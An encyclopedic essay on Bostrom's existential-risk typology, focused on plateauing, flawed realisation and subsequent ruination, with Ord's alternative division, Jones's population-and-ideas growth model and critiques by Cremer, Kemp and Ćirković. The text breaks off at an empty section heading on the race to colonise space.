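# Plateauing, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination in Bostrom's typology of existential risks, and why causal-pathway diagrams fit them badly

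## Existential risk and Bostrom's four classes

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will lose its long-term future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term this meaning in 2002 and revised the definition a decade later into the form that most writers now quote. Human extinction is the obvious case, but Bostrom also counts some futures in which people or their descendants survive for a very long time, perhaps in comfort, and still lose most of what they could have achieved.

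Plateauing, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination are futures of this kind. In plateauing, technological progress stops permanently at a level far below what is possible. In flawed realisation, humanity acquires nearly all possible technology, but in a way that puts most of the possible value out of reach. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches that level of technology with good prospects but later loses them. Besides these three and extinction, Bostrom lists two kinds of civilisational collapse that humanity could survive.

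In 2020 Michael Aird and colleagues at Convergence Analysis, a research group, drew diagrams of the causal paths to existential catastrophe, but said they had not designed the diagrams for plateauing, flawed realisation or subsequent ruination. Whether these three futures are hard to diagram this way depends largely on how Bostrom defined them.

### The definitions

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or to cause the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential to develop in desirable ways. Either outcome is an existential catastrophe, and the risk is the chance that it will happen. Writers often confuse the risk with the catastrophe. Aird collected examples in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*. In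 one, Millett and Snyder-Beattie modelled each pandemic of a certain type as having a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". They must have meant a catastrophe, since any global pandemic already carries some risk of one.

The definition does not quantify "drastic" or "potential". In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, the philosopher Toby Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague, but he requires that the greater part of the potential is gone and that very little remains. Aird would add "the vast majority" to the definition so that readers don't think the loss must be total.

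Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, and "intelligent" to mean capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. Humanity in this sense would still exist if our descendants changed themselves so much that they could no longer interbreed with present-day humans, and Bostrom thinks such a change might be very desirable. He adds that permanently preventing all such transformations might itself be an existential catastrophe. Under this definition, machine successors can also carry on humanity's future, well or badly.

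Technological maturity is the benchmark for all of Bostrom's four classes. A technologically mature civilisation has capabilities that put its economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. His examples are space colonisation by self-replicating probes, the enhancement of human biology, and computers powerful enough to run whole-brain emulations (software that reproduces the workings of a brain) and superintelligent artificial minds. A civilisation counts as mature if it could develop and deploy these technologies quickly and easily, even if it never chooses to.

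### The four classes

Bostrom speaks of classes of existential risk, though strictly, as Aird remarks, they are types of existential catastrophe.

| Class | Definition | Subclasses |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity | None |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | Unrecovered collapse; plateauing; recurrent collapse |
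| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a dismally and irremediably flawed way | Unconsummated realisation (humanity never puts mature technology to good use); ephemeral realisation (a good start is bound to degenerate because of how humanity reached maturity) |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, and later developments ruin them permanently | None |

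The same scheme works as a series of yes/no questions, in which the first "no" fixes the class:

1. Does humanity survive? If not, and it had not yet reached maturity, the outcome is human extinction.
2. Does humanity ever reach technological maturity? If not, the outcome is permanent stagnation.
3. Is the way it reaches maturity sound, or at least not dismally and irremediably flawed? If not, the outcome is a flawed realisation.
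4. Do the good prospects last? If not, the outcome is subsequent ruination.

If every answer is "yes", there has been no existential catastrophe. This is true even if humanity eventually dies out, for instance in the heat death of the universe, as long as it has by then realised a reasonably large part of its potential. Bostrom calls such an ending an existential success.

The brightening sun may make the Earth uninhabitable in around a billion years, and a civilisation that never acquires the means to leave will then die out before reaching maturity. Bostrom accepts a version of this for recurrent collapse, saying in a note that the cycles are not strictly never-ending and finish in extinction. Read literally, the definition of human extinction covers these futures too. Permanent stagnation is a separate class only if "survives" means that humanity lasts for a very long time, and Bostrom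 does not say how long. A world that plateaued and then destroyed itself two centuries later could go in either class.

Plateauing is the only one of the three kinds of permanent stagnation in which civilisation never collapses. In unrecovered collapse, humanity loses much of its present economic and technological capability and never regains it. In recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers for a very long time without reaching maturity. Neither is extinction, so a study of "non-extinction" risks has to include both of them as well. Bostrom defines all three kinds of permanent stagnation in purely descriptive terms, whereas his definitions of flawed realisation and subsequent ruination involve a judgement about value.

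### Why a surviving future can rank with extinction

Bostrom considers the other three classes comparable in seriousness to extinction because he measures a catastrophe by the future that humanity loses. The world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust barely show on a graph of world population over the last century, and he argues that an existential catastrophe would differ from them in more than the size of the fall in population. Derek Parfit made a similar point in 1984, when he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. He believed most people would think the opposite.

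How much humanity stands to lose depends on how many lives the future could hold, and Bostrom gives several estimates, all meant as lower bounds. For the Earth alone, he follows Parfit in supposing that the planet stays habitable for a billion years, and adds that it can sustain a billion people at a time. That makes 10^18 years of life, or at least 10^16 lives of normal length. If biological humans spread through the reachable universe, the figure rises to 10^34 years of life, assuming that for every thousand stars there is one planet where a billion people could live for a billion years.

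Bostrom's largest headline figure is 10^54 years of subjective experience, or 10^52 lives of ordinary length, assuming that future minds run mainly on computers. He borrows an estimate that one star could power 10^42 operations per second in computers built with advanced nanotechnology, and he assumes that a human brain performs 10^17. A single star could then support 10^25 minds at once. He takes stars to last five billion years on average, so each would yield about 5 × 10^34 years of experience. Multiplying this by the number of stars within reach gives the total. He concedes that some inputs are debatable but thinks an error of a few orders of magnitude would make little difference to the conclusion.

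Bostrom also needs ethical assumptions to turn numbers of lives into a ranking of catastrophes. He supposes that lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value does not depend on when it takes place or whether the person already exists. Under these assumptions, even the Earth-only estimate implies that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives.

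The choice of estimate matters more if humanity survives than if it goes extinct, because extinction forfeits the future on any estimate. If humanity plateaued but kept a billion people alive on Earth for the full billion years, it would still produce all 10^16 lives of the Earth-only estimate. The only loss would be in the quality of those lives, which Bostrom expects further progress to improve considerably by relieving disease, poverty and injustice. On the estimate of 10^52 lives, the same plateau would produce only one part in 10^36 of the possible total. The case for ranking a comfortable plateau with extinction therefore depends heavily on space colonisation and software minds. Someone who doubts that software could have experiences, or that merely possible lives count in this way, has reason to consider the plateau much less bad than extinction.

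Other critics dispute the arithmetic. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that calculations of the value of reducing existential risk often use cumulative risk when they should use risk per period, ignore background risk, and neglect population dynamics. He finds that correcting these mistakes lowers the value substantially below the leading estimates. His argument concerns how much good it does to reduce the risk, so one could accept it in full and still keep the four classes. Bostrom also gives a reason for concern that does not depend on adding up lives, citing the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the future of humanity as a vast shared project that commands some loyalty. An existential catastrophe would end that project or drastically narrow its scope, and a permanent plateau could do the latter.

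### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Eleven years earlier, Bostrom (2002) had classified these risks differently in *Existential Risks*, using terms taken partly from T. S. Eliot's lines about the way the world ends. The benchmark then was posthumanity, meaning a society of technologically highly enhanced beings with much greater intellectual and physical capacities and much longer lives. The right-hand column lists inexact matches based on the two papers' definitions.

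| Category in 2002 | Definition | Nearest class in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Bangs | Earth-originating intelligent life dies out in a relatively sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate | Human extinction |
| Crunches | Human life continues in some form, but humanity can never develop into posthumanity | Permanent stagnation |
| Shrieks | Humanity attains some form of posthumanity, but an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable | Flawed realisation, mainly unconsummated |
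| Whimpers | A posthuman civilisation arises and gradually, irrevocably loses all or nearly all of what we value | Ephemeral realisation or subsequent ruination |

A bang had to be sudden, while the later class of human extinction can happen at any speed but must come before humanity reaches maturity. Crunches match the later classes more closely. Bostrom's examples of crunches included a society that cannot recover from a cataclysm because the easily available resources have run out, which is an unrecovered collapse. They also included a world government that halts technological progress, and "technological arrest", in which the transition to posthumanity proves too difficult. Both would now count as plateauing. The examples did not include recurrent collapse, which appears in Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) as one of four families of scenarios, alongside extinction, plateau and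 posthumanity. In 2013 he grouped it with plateauing under permanent stagnation.

The line between crunches and shrieks could depend on who counts as posthuman. In a note, Bostrom considers a badly programmed superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely. If the machine is advanced enough to be a form of posthumanity, the outcome is a shriek rather than a crunch. The same question arises in the later scheme, since Earth-originating intelligent life can include machines and a machine civilisation can be technologically mature.

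Of Bostrom's 2002 classes, whimpers changed most in the 2013 revision. In 2002 he gave two main examples: evolutionary competition that erodes the things we value, and conquest or destruction by a hostile extraterrestrial civilisation. He called the second a whimper because a civilisation spread across galaxies would take a long time to destroy. In 2013 the two examples went into separate classes. Competition that nobody can stop, because humanity reached maturity without the means to coordinate globally, is now an ephemeral realisation. The destruction by hostile aliens of a future that began well is subsequent ruination. The classification now depends on whether the loss was already bound to happen, given how humanity reached maturity, or arose from something later, and no longer on how slowly it happens. Bostrom also names simulators as possible adversaries in subsequent ruination, whereas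 in 2002 he had listed the shutdown of a simulated world among the bangs.

### Ord's division

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, classifies existential catastrophes by the kind of world that humanity cannot get out of. This may be a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world where civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form, with little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia). Bostrom's classes depend instead on how far humanity's technology has come when things go wrong, so the two divisions cut across each other.

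Plateauing has to go under dystopia, since both people and civilisation remain, although "terrible" is an odd word for a world that may be somewhat richer than today's. Ord nonetheless says, in a passage quoted by Convergence Analysis, that if our potential greatly exceeds the present state of civilisation, simply locking in that state would be an existential catastrophe. His example is an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress. He admits this may sound strange and compares it to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child does not suffer immediately, but the long-term outcome may be catastrophic.

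How far one agrees will depend on one's ethics. *Dystopia*, an encyclopaedia entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, considers a world in which everyone for ever enjoys the life of the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries. A classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, may count even that world as a dystopia, because worlds optimised for positive experience would contain far more happiness.

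Most of flawed realisation also falls under dystopia. Ord calls a dystopia undesired if none of the people living in it want it, enforced if some do and desired if most do. One of Bostrom's examples of unconsummated realisation is a rich and capable civilisation of machines without consciousness, and the EA Forum entry treats such a world as a desired dystopia. A repressive global regime would be an enforced dystopia whether it froze technology at today's level or ruled with mature technology, though Bostrom would class the first as a plateau and the second as a flawed realisation.

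Subsequent ruination has no fixed place in Ord's division. Aliens, for example, would cause extinction if they killed everyone but a dystopia if they enslaved everyone. Recurrent collapse is also hard to place, because civilisation keeps recovering and is never permanently lost.

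## Plateauing: technological progress that stops for good

Bostrom spends only a few sentences on plateauing. He defines it by how far technology eventually gets, regardless of how fast it is changing. A civilisation has plateaued if its technology will never pass some ceiling that is far below maturity, though perhaps somewhat above today's level. Its technology may still keep improving beneath that ceiling by smaller and smaller steps. Growth that keeps slowing down need not be a plateau, since it may still pass any given level eventually.

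Both kinds of collapse can keep technology below the same ceiling for a million years, but a plateau can do so without anything bringing civilisation down. Slow growth eventually leads to technological maturity if there is enough time, but there may not be. If technology grew by one part in a billion a year for the billion years that the Earth may stay habitable, it would increase by a factor of only 2.7, so a civilisation growing that slowly would lose about as much as one that had stopped.

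A long pause is harder to tell from a plateau. If progress stops for ten thousand years and then resumes, many generations go without its benefits, but humanity can still reach maturity. Bostrom calls a delay of even several million years brief when discussing how soon a civilisation puts cosmic resources to good use. People living through the first thousand years of a standstill could not tell from their technology whether they were in a pause or on a plateau. They would have to know why progress had stopped and whether that cause could ever go away.

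The definition concerns only technology, so almost any kind of daily life is compatible with it. People on a plateau could live in a police state, or they could have ended poverty by sharing what they already produce, and their art, law and morals could go on developing. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) describes a pleasant version, in which humans live sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress. They would lack what only new technology could bring, such as much longer lives or homes beyond the solar system, but they might not miss it. Aird remarks in the Convergence Analysis essay that a plateau could happen very slowly, or without anyone recognising it as a catastrophe.

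### A regime that blocks new technology

Bostrom thinks the rapid social and technological change of modern times makes plateauing look less imminent, but he can imagine a stable global regime that blocks further technological progress. Ubiquitous surveillance and neurochemical manipulation (controlling people's behaviour through their brain chemistry) might make such a regime impossible to overthrow.

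The regime would have to be global, because a country outside it could carry on inventing and eventually overtake it. It would need enough technology to control everyone, but it would have to stop there, since rulers who reached technological maturity would bring about a flawed realisation instead. Its rulers might choose to stop because new industries enrich new groups, who may want a share of power. Bostrom gives neither a probability nor a historical example for this scenario.

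People might also build such a regime to prevent a different catastrophe. Bostrom compares technological discovery to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a discovery that makes it easy to cause extremely widespread harm and against which no effective defence is feasible. If many people had access to one, somebody would use it. Bostrom says the atomic bomb could have been a black ball, but building one takes fissile material that is rare and expensive.

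*Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, by the astronomer Ćirković, examines the vulnerable world hypothesis, the form Bostrom gave this idea in 2019. Under this hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, people have very diverse motives, and the world has limited capacity for preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom proposes strengthening both policing and governance.

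Bostrom had already identified a problem with this remedy in 2013. He warned that global coordination strong enough to monitor everyone continually, or to censor dangerous information indefinitely, would create serious existential risks if it lacked adequate safeguards, including permanent stagnation under a repressive totalitarian regime. Without such control, a black ball might cause an unrecovered collapse, since Bostrom also lists a discovery of this kind among the things that could permanently prevent recovery.

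The two dangers may not last equally long. In 2019 Bostrom defined devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Humanity could recover from a disaster of that size, but not from a regime that had made itself permanent. So if existential risk is the only concern, global control is worth having only if it removes more risk of permanent loss than it adds.

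Ćirković offers his two proposals as additions to Bostrom's policies, but he also criticises the urn metaphor behind those policies. The urn makes discovery look random, which leaves governments to police dangerous inventions after they appear. He would rather map the space of possible technologies in advance and steer research away from the dangerous branches. He also argues that totalitarianism produces a significant fraction of the people who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Expanded surveillance and policing could therefore radicalise more people, even if the authorities meant well. If he is right, these measures could increase both the risk of a plateau and the number of people willing to use a black ball.

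His evidence for the second point is thin. His main case is Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards beat her father to death. He answers the worry that mapping is too complex by recalling experts who wrongly declared other things impossible, but their mistakes do not show that mapping is possible. A detailed map of easily made weapons would also help anyone who wanted to make one, so somebody would have to keep it secret, and Bostrom considers indefinite secrecy dangerous.

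### Giving technology up

Humanity could also agree to stop developing technology, as in Ord's example of an irrevocable relinquishment. He compares this to parents not educating their child, which fits in that the people who decide are not the ones who lose the most. The comparison is weaker in another respect, because an uneducated adult can see what is missing by living among educated people and can often still learn, whereas people on a plateau have no more advanced civilisation to compare themselves with. The decision is a catastrophe in Ord's sense only if later generations cannot reverse it.

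It is hard to see what would make relinquishment irrevocable. One generation can stop its own research, but its descendants can start again unless something prevents them. An unusually durable taboo might prevent them, or an institution with the power to enforce a ban. With such an institution, relinquishment leads to much the same regime as before, except that people consented to it at the start. Every state may also have to take part. Bostrom makes this point about giving up dangerous lines of research, where a single defector could cancel the benefits.

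In the 2019 paper, as Ćirković quotes it, Bostrom wrote that technological relinquishment in its general form "looks exceedingly unpromising". He was judging it as a way to make the world safe, but if a general ban would not hold, it is also an unlikely route to a plateau. Ćirković replies that repairing a car looks impossible to someone who doesn't know its parts, but a mechanic with a rough mental map of the engine does it every day. With a map of technologies, humanity could give up a few dangerous branches and continue along the rest. That would be a plateau only if every route to technological maturity ran through the forbidden branches.

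### Running out of researchers

Progress could level off without anybody deciding to stop it. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, the economist Jones (2022) asks what happens to living standards if the world's population shrinks for good instead of stabilising. A constant population needs slightly more than two children per woman, and women in rich countries already have fewer than two on average. In the 2019 United Nations figures he uses, the average is 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. In his model new ideas come from people, so a shrinking population produces fewer new ideas.

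Let A be the stock of ideas, which stands for the level of technology, and N the number of people. N shrinks at a constant rate η, and ideas accumulate according to the equation

dA/dt = α N^λ A^(1−β)

Here α is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ determines how much the number of people matters. If λ is 1, half as many people produce half as many new ideas. The exponent β determines how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. Dividing the equation by A gives technology's growth rate, α N^λ A^(−β). If β is 3, then each time technology doubles, the growth rate for the same number of people falls to an eighth of what it was.

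The evidence for a large β comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, and find in various industries, products and firms that the number of researchers is rising substantially while their productivity falls sharply. Keeping up Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Warsh, in *The great productivity stagnation*, quotes their figure that research productivity in the United States as a whole halves every 13 years, so research effort would have to double in that time just to keep growth constant. From these case studies, Jones takes β to be about 3 if λ is 1, or about 2 if λ is 3/4.

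To find where technology ends up, write the population as N0 e^(−ηt), where N0 is its starting size, and bring the terms in A to one side:

A^(β−1) dA = α N0^λ e^(−ληt) dt

Integrating both sides from the starting level A0 at time zero gives

(A^β − A0^β) / β = α N0^λ (1 − e^(−ληt)) / (λη)

The initial growth rate g0 is α N0^λ A0^(−β). Multiplying through by β and dividing by A0^β therefore gives

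A / A0 = [1 + (β g0 / (λη)) (1 − e^(−ληt))]^(1/β)

The exponential term shrinks towards zero as time passes, so technology approaches a ceiling:

ceiling = A0 (1 + β g0 / (λη))^(1/β)

In the formula from Jones's paper, if technology initially grows by 2 per cent a year, the population shrinks by 1 per cent a year, β is 3 and λ is 1, then β g0 / (λη) is 6. The ceiling on technology is then the cube root of 7, or about 1.91, times its starting level. After a century, technology stands at 1.69 times its starting level, and the population has fallen to 37 per cent of its original size.

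Jones starts from growth of 1 per cent. With shrinkage of 1 per cent, income per person ends up 60 to 90 per cent above today's. The table applies his formulas to several cases. In the last row, β is zero, so ideas do not become harder to find, but there is still a ceiling.

| Initial growth per year | Population shrinkage per year | β | λ | Ceiling, as a multiple of the start | Years to cover half the rise |
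|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 3 | 1 | 1.91 | 43 |
| 1% | 1% | 3 | 1 | 1.59 | 49 |
| 1% | 1% | 2 | 3/4 | 1.91 | 73 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 3 | 1 | 1.91 | 86 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 2 | 3/4 | 2.52 | 133 |
| 1% | 1% | 0 | 1 | 2.72 | 97 |

Jones says half the rise would take 85 to 133 years when both rates are 1 per cent, but his formula gives those figures only if the population shrinks by 0.5 per cent a year. If it shrinks by 1 per cent a year, the formula gives 49 to 73 years, so the levelling-off would come sooner than his text suggests. The ceilings he reports are correct.

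It is less clear whether this future is a plateau in Bostrom's sense. A population that shrinks by 1 per cent a year for ever dies out, and one of eight billion would be down to a single person after about 2,300 years. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet, and in Bostrom's scheme it would probably count as extinction before maturity. For humanity to survive, the population must eventually stop shrinking, but then the ceiling disappears. Jones notes that a constant population keeps producing ideas, so living standards rise without bound, though ever more slowly. With initial growth of 2 per cent, β at 3 and a constant population, technology would double in about 117 years and reach ten times its starting level after some 17,000. Reaching a hundred times its starting level would take nearly 17 million years, which is extremely slow but still a small fraction of a billion years.

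The model produces a lasting plateau with a surviving population only with a further assumption, such as that knowledge gets lost. Jones leaves this out of his main model but mentions that historians know of fundamental ideas that vanished as civilisations declined. He also cites the economist Michael Kremer on Tasmania, where the stock of technology shrank over thousands of years, though Kremer thought such losses were probably of limited importance for the world as a whole. Suppose a constant population forgets a fixed share δ of its technology every year. Progress then stops when new ideas just replace the forgotten ones, at a technology level of A0 (g0/δ)^(1/β), where g0 is now the initial rate of discovery before losses. With discovery at 2 per cent, losses of a tenth of a per cent and β at 3, technology levels off permanently at 2.7 times its starting level.

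Research by machines could remove the limit, which is one reason Jones gives for not treating his results as a forecast. His other reasons are that medicine might reduce mortality to zero and that groups with high fertility might come to make up most of the population. If research is automated, N in the idea equation no longer counts only people. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model several sectors whose research makes research in the others more productive. They find that automating research can offset the diminishing returns to ideas, and derive a condition under which growth keeps accelerating.

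Other recent work expects a slower effect. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat production and research as sets of tasks that are all essential, so the scarcest task limits the total, however much machines produce of everything else. They call these tasks weak links. In their model, annual growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075 if automation continues as it has in American private business. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links, though real growth would run into physical limits first. These results are preliminary, and the calibration relies on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step that Jones and Tonetti call heroic. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise argues that growth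 will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

The Empty Planet outcome depends a good deal on that last step. If even one essential research task still needs people, and the number of people keeps falling towards zero, the flow of new ideas will fall too, unless the remaining people get better at the task fast enough to compensate. Partial automation would then raise the limit on technology without removing it. If machines can do all of research, a falling population no longer limits technology and so would not cause a plateau in this way.

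### Lost potential and unused potential

A civilisation at roughly today's level might remain free to resume research but never do so. Aird distinguishes an existential catastrophe from a future in which humanity keeps its potential but never uses it well, so by that distinction this civilisation has suffered no catastrophe. Bostrom's paper supports both this answer and the opposite one. His main definition requires the destruction of humanity's potential, which is intact here. But he defines permanent stagnation as surviving without ever reaching maturity, which is what happens to this civilisation. Elsewhere in the paper, he describes existential risk as threatening a permanent and drastic failure to realise humanity's potential, and never using that potential would fit this description.

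It also matters how close the civilisation is to maturity. Since a civilisation can be mature without using its technologies, one that could develop them within a few years but chooses not to has not plateaued. If it wastes that capability, the outcome is an unconsummated realisation. The difficult case is a civilisation that, like ours, would need much more research to reach maturity, but never does it.

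The second half of Jones's paper contains an example, although he does not discuss it in these terms. He lets families choose how many children to have and compares their choices with the policy that would be best for everyone. If society adopts that policy early enough, population and income grow for ever. If it waits until technology is growing by less than about 0.1 per cent a year, even the best policy eventually leads to the Empty Planet, because there is by then so much knowledge per person that an additional child's ideas add very little. Once the population starts shrinking under that policy, income rises by only another 31 per cent. Jones describes society as trapped, but people in the model could still have more children, and growth would then resume. They don't, because in the model's terms the benefit no longer justifies what they would give up. By Aird's distinction, most of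 their potential is unused, and they lose it only when too few people remain to rebuild a population.

It seems best to reserve plateauing for cases in which humanity can no longer advance its technology, and to treat a free refusal to do so as a pause, however long it lasts. The two call for different responses, because persuasion might end a refusal but could not restore a lost ability. The distinction is hard to apply over very long periods, though. If thousands of generations in a row declined to resume research, one would suspect that something was preventing them, perhaps a taboo or an institution that nobody could change any longer, and that the pause had become a plateau.

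### Is technological maturity a partisan benchmark?

Cremer and Kemp object to the whole classification using the example of a contented plateau that lasts a billion years. The typology puts that future in the same category as near-term extinction in a nuclear war, and they think many people would find it unintuitive to equate the two morally. They trace the benchmark of technological maturity to what they call the Techno-Utopian Approach, which combines transhumanism (the view that there is value in exploring ways of being that go beyond the present human condition), total utilitarianism (the view that one should maximise the total amount of well-being) and strong longtermism (the view that effects on the far future should sometimes decide what we do now). They argue that researchers who speak for humanity should not build one group's values into the definition of their subject.

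Cremer and Kemp's evidence that these values are rare is mostly indirect. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family to which utilitarianism belongs. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association with 760 responses, 90 per cent of respondents were men, and the median age was 30 to 33. That survey covers people who joined a transhumanist organisation, and Cremer and Kemp say nobody knows how many others share its premises. They cite no survey that asks people about a permanent plateau. They accept that a view's popularity has no bearing on whether it is right, but argue that relying on a single unusual view is risky when nobody knows which moral theory is correct.

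Bostrom's paper contains a partial reply. Permanent stagnation is a descriptive class, so one can call a future a plateau without disapproving of it. He also says that an existential catastrophe need not be bad all things considered, and could even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one. Cremer and Kemp go too far when they describe failure in his scheme as anything short of exploring every option and exploiting all available matter. For success, Bostrom requires only that humanity realise a reasonably large part of its potential.

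The reply does not settle the matter, because Bostrom also uses the category to say what people should do. He ranks stagnation alongside extinction in seriousness and proposes a rule of thumb, called maxipok, of maximising the probability that humanity avoids existential catastrophe. Under that rule, a contented plateau counts as a failure. Someone who thinks it would be a good future can accept the classification but has no reason to follow the rule in this case. Cremer and Kemp would study what could happen to humanity separately from which kinds of society are good or bad. Plateauing could still be used as the name of a possible future, and people who disagree about its value could still study how likely it is.

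Another of Bostrom's arguments depends less on transhumanism or utilitarianism. He says we may be badly mistaken about what is valuable, so we should preserve and improve humanity's ability to recognise value and act on it. That requires more technology, but also better judgement and coordination, and values that do not become corrupted. He doubts that the fastest route to technology is necessarily the best. The argument gives people with very different values a reason to oppose a plateau that nobody could leave, but much less reason to oppose a contented one whose inhabitants can still change their minds.

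## Flawed realisation: advanced technology, little value

A civilisation that never plateaus can still lose most of what it could have had. Mature technology would let it settle space and create minds of almost any kind, but it might use that power badly and be unable to correct the mistake. Bostrom's definition includes both parts. Humanity's arrival at technological maturity is "dismally" flawed if it enables only a small part of the value it could otherwise have realised, and "irremediably" flawed if nobody can feasibly put it right afterwards.

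The flaw must be both dismal and permanent. Bostrom expects general agreement that it would be dismal for a small population to live miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while great technological powers lie idle, but he calls this an existential catastrophe only if it is never reversed. A civilisation that permanently loses a tenth of the galaxies it could have reached still keeps most of the value, so its flaw is not dismal.

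The definition concerns humanity's prospects when it reaches maturity. A newly mature civilisation has one planet and perhaps some nearby parts of the solar system. Bostrom estimates that, because nothing travels faster than light, it would need billions of years to reach even 1 per cent of the resources it could eventually use. How well it does in its first million years therefore matters far less than how well it uses its resources afterwards.

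A flawed realisation is hard to recognise. Bostrom suggests that the best policy may be to save energy until the universe is older and colder, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information falls with temperature. For billions of years, a civilisation saving energy in this way might look just like one that would never put its technology to good use.

Waiting could also raise the standard by which we judge a future. Bostrom cites a limit of up to 10^121 irreversible computations for a civilisation that saved all the matter and energy within reach until the universe stopped cooling. His lower estimate, 10^54 years of software experience, would take about 3 × 10^78 operations. He gives 10^71, but that figure multiplies years by operations per second without converting the years to seconds. If value is proportional to computation, a civilisation that achieved the lower estimate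 in full would realise less than one part in 10^42 of the higher one. Bostrom says the higher figure would require technology that nobody has yet imagined. But without an agreed estimate of the total possible value, it is hard to say whether a civilisation has realised only "a small part" of it.

### Unconsummated realisation

In an unconsummated realisation, the technology works, but humanity never puts it to good use. In Bostrom's main example, intelligent but unconscious machines replace biological minds. The economy could be enormous, but there would arguably be nobody to benefit from it. A civilisation that wrongly believed its machines were conscious would have no obvious reason to stop replacing biological minds.

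Bostrom does not count this as extinction, because the machines are intelligent and originated on Earth. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, prefers to define extinction as the premature end of Earth-originating life that is both intelligent and sentient, which makes the same event an extinction. She also points out that it need not be a catastrophe, because machines without feelings could create many other beings whose lives go well.

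Consciousness might also survive in much smaller amounts than the available resources allow. Bostrom's estimates for the reachable universe were 10^34 years of life for biological humans and 10^54 for software minds. If a year of each is worth the same, a human civilisation that settled every suitable planet and lived happily would realise only one part in 10^20 of the possible value. Few people would call this a catastrophe, but to justify that they would need the same doubts about software minds or merely possible lives that can make a comfortable plateau look less bad.

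In another of Bostrom's cases, there is a vast amount of experience, but its quality is poor because the minds are far less happy than they could have been. This future need not involve any suffering. It could come about if a civilisation copied minds for their productivity and ignored whether they enjoyed their lives.

Finally, the future might contain vast numbers of very happy minds and still lack some other crucial ingredient. Bostrom doesn't name it, but the passage he quotes from Robert Adams mentions justice, scientific knowledge, philosophical understanding and the arts, all of which a world of blissful minds could lack. Someone who thinks only happiness has value will deny that this case is possible, so even the list of examples is not neutral between ethical theories. Bostrom adds in a note that a mature civilisation that never helped wild animals might also count as flawed, if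 relieving their suffering is an important value.

These examples show how a future could be dismal, but not why a rich and capable civilisation could not improve it. A civilisation whose members were free to change course but never did would have unused potential, like the one that freely declines to resume research. A flawed realisation needs something that keeps the mistake in place, such as a repressive regime or machines that have no reason to create anyone who would object.

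### Ephemeral realisation

An ephemeral realisation begins well but cannot last. In Bostrom's main example, the new civilisation has fractures that are bound to split it into competing factions. It may then be impossible to reunite them, and the transition to maturity may have been humanity's last and best chance to form a singleton.

Bostrom (2006), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A singleton might be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that everyone follows because its followers give each other preferential treatment. All singletons can solve global coordination problems.

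A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. The timing may matter so much because a government on Earth can no longer make rules that bind everyone once colonies can support and defend themselves.

Rivalry could then wear down a good civilisation in several ways. Major powers could go to war, though Bostrom doubts that the war would last for ever, since a treaty or a conquest could end it permanently. Even the threat of war can lead powers to waste a great deal on arms and prevent useful cooperation.

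Competition between peaceful minds could do more lasting damage. Suppose that 999 out of every thousand machine minds spend part of their income on friendship, art or play, and the other one spends everything on acquiring resources and copying itself. If this gives the second kind a growth advantage of 0.1 per cent a year, the two kinds will be equally common after about 6,900 years. After another 6,900 years, only one mind in a thousand will be of the first kind. This can happen without any individual changing its values. The minds that enjoy life could agree to restrain the others, but without a singleton they may be unable to enforce the agreement. A singleton could remove the advantage with a tax, which is one form of what Bostrom calls reshaping the fitness function.

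### The race to colonise space

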